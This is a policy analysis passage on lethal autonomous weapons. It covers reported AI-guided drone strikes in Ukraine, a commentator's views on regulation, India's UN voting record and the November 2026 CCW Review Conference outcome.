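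He was right that cheap drones would become important. In 2026 the United States used a new attack drone, LUCAS, against Iran. Each one costs $35,000 to produce, while Pradhan puts a Tomahawk at more than $2.4 million. LUCAS can manoeuvre autonomously and in swarms, but again this is autonomy in movement rather than targeting. In Ukraine, drones have moved closer to choosing targets. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Russian Shahed drone with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. That October, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone that identifies and selects targets independently.

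Still, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that drones that chose their own targets remained experimental in mid-2026. The two sides had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen.

One of these experiments apparently killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The original report was Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), in the New York Times. Russian operators had programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to a particular gas station. Near the station, the drone chose its own exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target.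 The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

The evidence for the drone's autonomy is good but incomplete. Investigators found that the Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators also found Jetson Orin modules inside the drones, small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the modules were genuine. But those photographs showed two other drones, and Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians.

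The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone flying to preset coordinates would not need an operator either. The computer could have been there just for navigation, since it held images of the terrain for following landmarks. The claim that the drone selected targets depends on its code. Ukrainian officials say they read the code and that it showed the kinds of object the drone would attack. They had good access to the evidence, but they are also a party to the war. It seems likely that the drone chose its final target, but outsiders have confirmed only the hardware.

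If the officials are right, the drone shows how people can avoid Lele's problem of the confused missile by choosing the place themselves and training software to recognise the object. But the drone had far less freedom than the label "fully autonomous" suggests. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer interviewed, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

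The deaths came from a navigation failure, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the drone mistook people for targets. This does not excuse the people who sent it. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime, even though the civilians were not the target. Ukrainian air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing the drones on gas station pumps and tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres. People chose to target gas stations, and a more accurate drone would have carried out that decision more effectively.

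Lele's argument from speed does not explain this drone either. A gas station does not move, so nobody needed to make a split-second decision. The drone's more likely attraction is that it needs no radio link and no pilot, since drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine. Lele's list of advantages explains it better, because it includes lower costs and the absence of people near the weapon. The six drones were hardly a swarm in his sense, though, because without radio signals between them they could not easily have made decisions together the way he says Perdix does.

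An earlier Ukrainian test would be more significant if it happened as reported, because the targets were people. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a claim by drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications link around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without human input into the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. It could be difficult to prove or disprove, because drones that fly without a data link may leave no operator logs or video.

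## Regulation: Lele's view, India's position and the result in Geneva

In one short passage on regulation, Lele writes that it is "high time" for states to develop norms and principles to guide and constrain research into LAWS and their eventual deployment. Because states are quickly building LAWS into their most modern weapons, he thinks the situation "even calls for" a treaty or multilateral regime to "regulate or even prohibit them if needed". He doesn't say what would make a prohibition necessary or who would decide, and he gives no date for either international rules or a ban.

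In the article's conclusion, however, Lele expects armed forces to keep using these weapons, and tells them to "navigate the legal challenges, arms control and moral issues" so that they can retain them in their arsenals. This makes arms control sound like an obstacle. He probably has in mind rules that would exempt missile defences, since in his final sentence he asks for "appropriate regulations and legal frameworks" and does not mention prohibition.

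Lele reports that scientists and scholars have called for a ban, but he does not join them. He also reports that Amitai and Oren Etzioni claim "morality will coevolve with technological development" and expect people to become more comfortable with AI in weapons. He then writes that "these arguments establish" the need for norms, but they hardly do, because a government that expected morality to adapt would have a reason to wait. The worries he lists earlier, about civilians, accountability and an arms race, support his conclusion much better.

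Lele suggests using drones as a "test bed" for the law on LAWS, because the technology and some of the legal questions are already familiar. But the armed drones he names, the Predator and the Reaper, are remotely controlled, so rules for them would not address the hardest question, which is what to do when no person selects the target.

### Lele's articles of 2026

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where, by Lele's count, 86 countries signed a declaration. In *AI Impact Summit 2026*, published in The Wire, Lele criticised the declaration for failing to address risks such as LAWS, algorithmic bias and the misuse of surveillance. He also objected that it relied entirely on voluntary measures. He accepted these as a way to begin, since pushing "prematurely for binding legal mechanisms" might drive important participants away. But he thought it "somewhat unrealistic"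 to expect everyone to comply voluntarily, and he wanted India to start pushing the debate towards an eventual binding framework.

Lele mentions LAWS only once here, in his list of omissions, and does not propose a treaty on them. Still, his reasoning applies to weapons fairly easily. In 2019 he hoped that norms would establish expectations about proper conduct, but by 2026 he expected the major AI companies and states to put competitive advantage first. Anyone who believes that should also doubt that the eleven non-binding guiding principles from Geneva will restrain armies, though Lele does not draw this conclusion himself.

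Lele's second article, *Anthropic and AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Lele, 2026), appeared on 6 March, during the Iran war. It discussed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous targeting and surveillance, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. American forces reportedly kept using Claude in Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

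Lele wrote that LAWS are "fundamentally threatening the traditional framework of Just War Theory", the body of thought on when and how it is right to fight. This warning is stronger than any in the 2019 article, but his remedies were modest: watchful oversight, rigorous testing and ethical safeguards. He mentioned a 2015 open letter in which researchers urged a ban on weapons "beyond meaningful human control", but he did not endorse the ban or call for a treaty.

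Lele found it "heartening" that a private company would take a stand. But by his own account, OpenAI reached a deal with the government within hours of the failure of Anthropic's talks. OpenAI's chief executive said the same limits would apply, and Lele could not see why the government would then have changed suppliers. Because a company can refuse only for itself, the episode supports his February argument for binding rules more than his hopes for corporate ethics.

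### How India has voted, and why

MP-IDSA lists both articles with a note that the views are personal, so India's position has to be judged from its own votes and statements. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on LAWS every year from 2023 to 2025. Each draft went to the First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, before going to the full Assembly. India's vote in the committee changed every year.

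| Year and draft | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | India's vote in the committee | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, L.56 | 164–5–8 | Against | 152–4–11 |
| 2024, L.77 | 161–3–13 | Abstained | 166–3–15 |
| 2025, L.41 | 156–5–8 | For | 164–6–7 |

The committee figures come from three notices by the campaign Stop Killer Robots: *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. For the full Assembly, the 2023 count comes from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and the 2024 and 2025 counts come from UN records. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count for the 2026 resolution.

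CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists India among the draft's five opponents in 2023, with Belarus and Mali. Russia also announced a vote against it, and the UN General Assembly transcript shows its delegate arguing that the draft was aimed at undermining the GGE. In the full Assembly a year later, India abstained as part of a larger group that included China, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine, according to University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

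India explained its abstention in *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2024). It considered the CCW the right forum because the talks there aim to balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives", and it thought parallel processes duplicated effort and spending. It wanted states to build on the GGE's work by reaching common understandings, "particularly on definitions", and warned against bringing in "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement", without naming any.

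India voted in favour a year later, but this may not show a change of mind, because the resolution had also changed. In 2024 the Assembly had approved consultations in New York, outside the CCW. In 2025 states asked the CCW to finish its elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations, which brought the resolution closer to India's preferred forum. In *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2025), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate India's concerns and stressed that the GGE was working by consensus and "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument.

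Neither explanation rejects a binding treaty or calls it premature. The 2024 statement comes close to saying it is too early, because a state that still wants agreement on what the weapons are is unlikely to be ready to negotiate rules for them. By 2025 India was willing to discuss the contents of an instrument as long as nobody assumed it would be a treaty.

India has been firmer about human rights law. The 2025 resolution affirms that this law applies to autonomous weapons, and India abstained on that paragraph after voting against a similar one in 2024. India explained its position more fully when it voted for a separate resolution on military AI, saying that IHL governs armed conflict and that it accepts no human rights obligations there (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)*, 2025). This matters because IHL generally lets soldiers kill enemy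 fighters on sight, while human rights law allows the state to kill only when it is strictly necessary to protect life. India's argument also doesn't cover an automated gun at a border in peacetime, where IHL would not normally apply because there is no armed conflict.

India's explanations contain little about LAWS and security beyond the phrase "military necessity". Their passages on anti-personnel mines reveal more about its thinking on security. India says it wants to eliminate these mines eventually, but that this would be much easier with effective and affordable alternatives for their "legitimate defensive role". It praises the CCW's protocol on mines for taking account of the defence needs of states, "especially those with long borders".

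India does not extend this argument to LAWS, but it easily could, since it has long, disputed borders with China and Pakistan. Automated guns might be one of the alternatives to mines that India is waiting for. A strict treaty on LAWS could then take away a replacement for the mines that other states want India to give up.

### Where Lele and his government agree

Lele and India both accept that armed forces have legitimate uses for these weapons. Neither asks for an immediate ban, and both leave room for an international instrument later. Lele's warning in February about premature rules also resembles India's caution, although he was writing about AI in general.

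Lele and India seem to differ on definitions. India wanted a common understanding of what LAWS are, while Lele thought a "foolproof definition" impossible. But India did not ask for a perfect definition, and negotiators can make do with a workable one.

There is no evidence that Lele and the Indian government agree on other points. In his article, Lele describes the CCW talks but does not argue that they are better than talks in the General Assembly, and he does not discuss human rights law. He wants India to lead a debate about binding rules for AI, which goes further than anything in the government's explanations of its votes on LAWS.

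### The case for a treaty and India's objections

Supporters of a treaty argue mainly that it is urgent. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from 18 November, urged governments not to wait any longer if they want people to keep meaningful control over weapons. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that armies are already deploying autonomous technology and that delay puts civilians at risk. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia that July make this argument harder to dismiss, though a treaty would have helped there only if Russia had joined and obeyed it.

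India has a real argument for preferring the CCW, because the main military powers are all members, but each of them can also block a decision there. Human Rights Watch blamed a small number of states, "notably the United States", for the lack of a negotiating mandate even in the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, although those states had no veto in the Assembly.

A treaty negotiated outside the CCW might leave out the countries that matter most. Its supporters can answer that treaties also influence states that don't join them, and India's own conduct gives this some support. India has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which governments negotiated outside the CCW, but it observes a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines. On the other hand, India stopped producing non-detectable mines because of a CCW protocol. This supports India's position, since it shows that the CCW, though slower,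 has produced at least one binding rule that India follows.

The objection about duplication is weaker. The CCW has 128 parties and the UN has 193 members, so roughly a third of the world's governments can attend the Geneva talks only as observers. According to Stop Killer Robots, the New York consultations were the first talks on the subject to include all states. They repeated some of the work in Geneva, but they included governments that had no say there.

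India's request for definitions was reasonable in 2024 but is less persuasive now. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining LAWS, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group works by consensus, so India must at least have chosen not to block the text. To reach agreement, the countries accepted a report that the United States and Russia had otherwise weakened considerably.

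The argument from military necessity depends on what a treaty would prohibit. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. It would restrict the rest, for instance by limiting their targets, the area they cover and how long they operate. Iron Dome and a ship's close-in gun could probably stay in service under these rules, so most of the weapons Lele describes give no reason to oppose the rules. But the rules would ban an automated gun that shot at people crossing a border. If India wants to keep that option, agreeing on definitions will not resolve its disagreement with the ICRC.

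### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their Seventh Review Conference, a meeting they hold about every five years. The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. It had majority support, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

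*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold plainly wanted a treaty, and the account of Russia's objections is partly second-hand because the final drafting took place behind closed doors. But the successive drafts clearly show how the proposal shrank.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
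| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text, Saturday morning | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia had already disrupted the conference on Monday by blocking the agenda. Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Early on Saturday, Russia also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both terms were out of the draft. The United States had helped to weaken the earlier drafts, but Løvold attributes the last refusal to Russia alone.

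The talks will now continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). News outlets described the agreement differently. The New Indian Express ran the AFP report under the headline *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the agreement watered-down and noted that it left open whether any future measures would be binding.

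States made some progress. The GGE's previous task was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument, and states have now agreed to draw up the instrument itself. The loss of the word "negotiate" may matter less than it first seemed. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, so it was clear from the start that the result would be a treaty. An "instrument" could be a protocol or a political declaration, and any CCW party can still block a protocol.

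The outcome is very close to what India described in 2025, which was work inside the CCW, by consensus, with the legal status undecided. This does not show that India caused the outcome, and Løvold does not name India among the states that weakened the text. Pakistan had told delegates on Tuesday that the conference's decision would make or break the convention's credibility.

Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could write a treaty without the countries that object, as happened with the Mine Ban Treaty. India would probably stay out at first. It has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and in 2025 it abstained on a resolution about the Arms Trade Treaty, which was also concluded outside the CCW.
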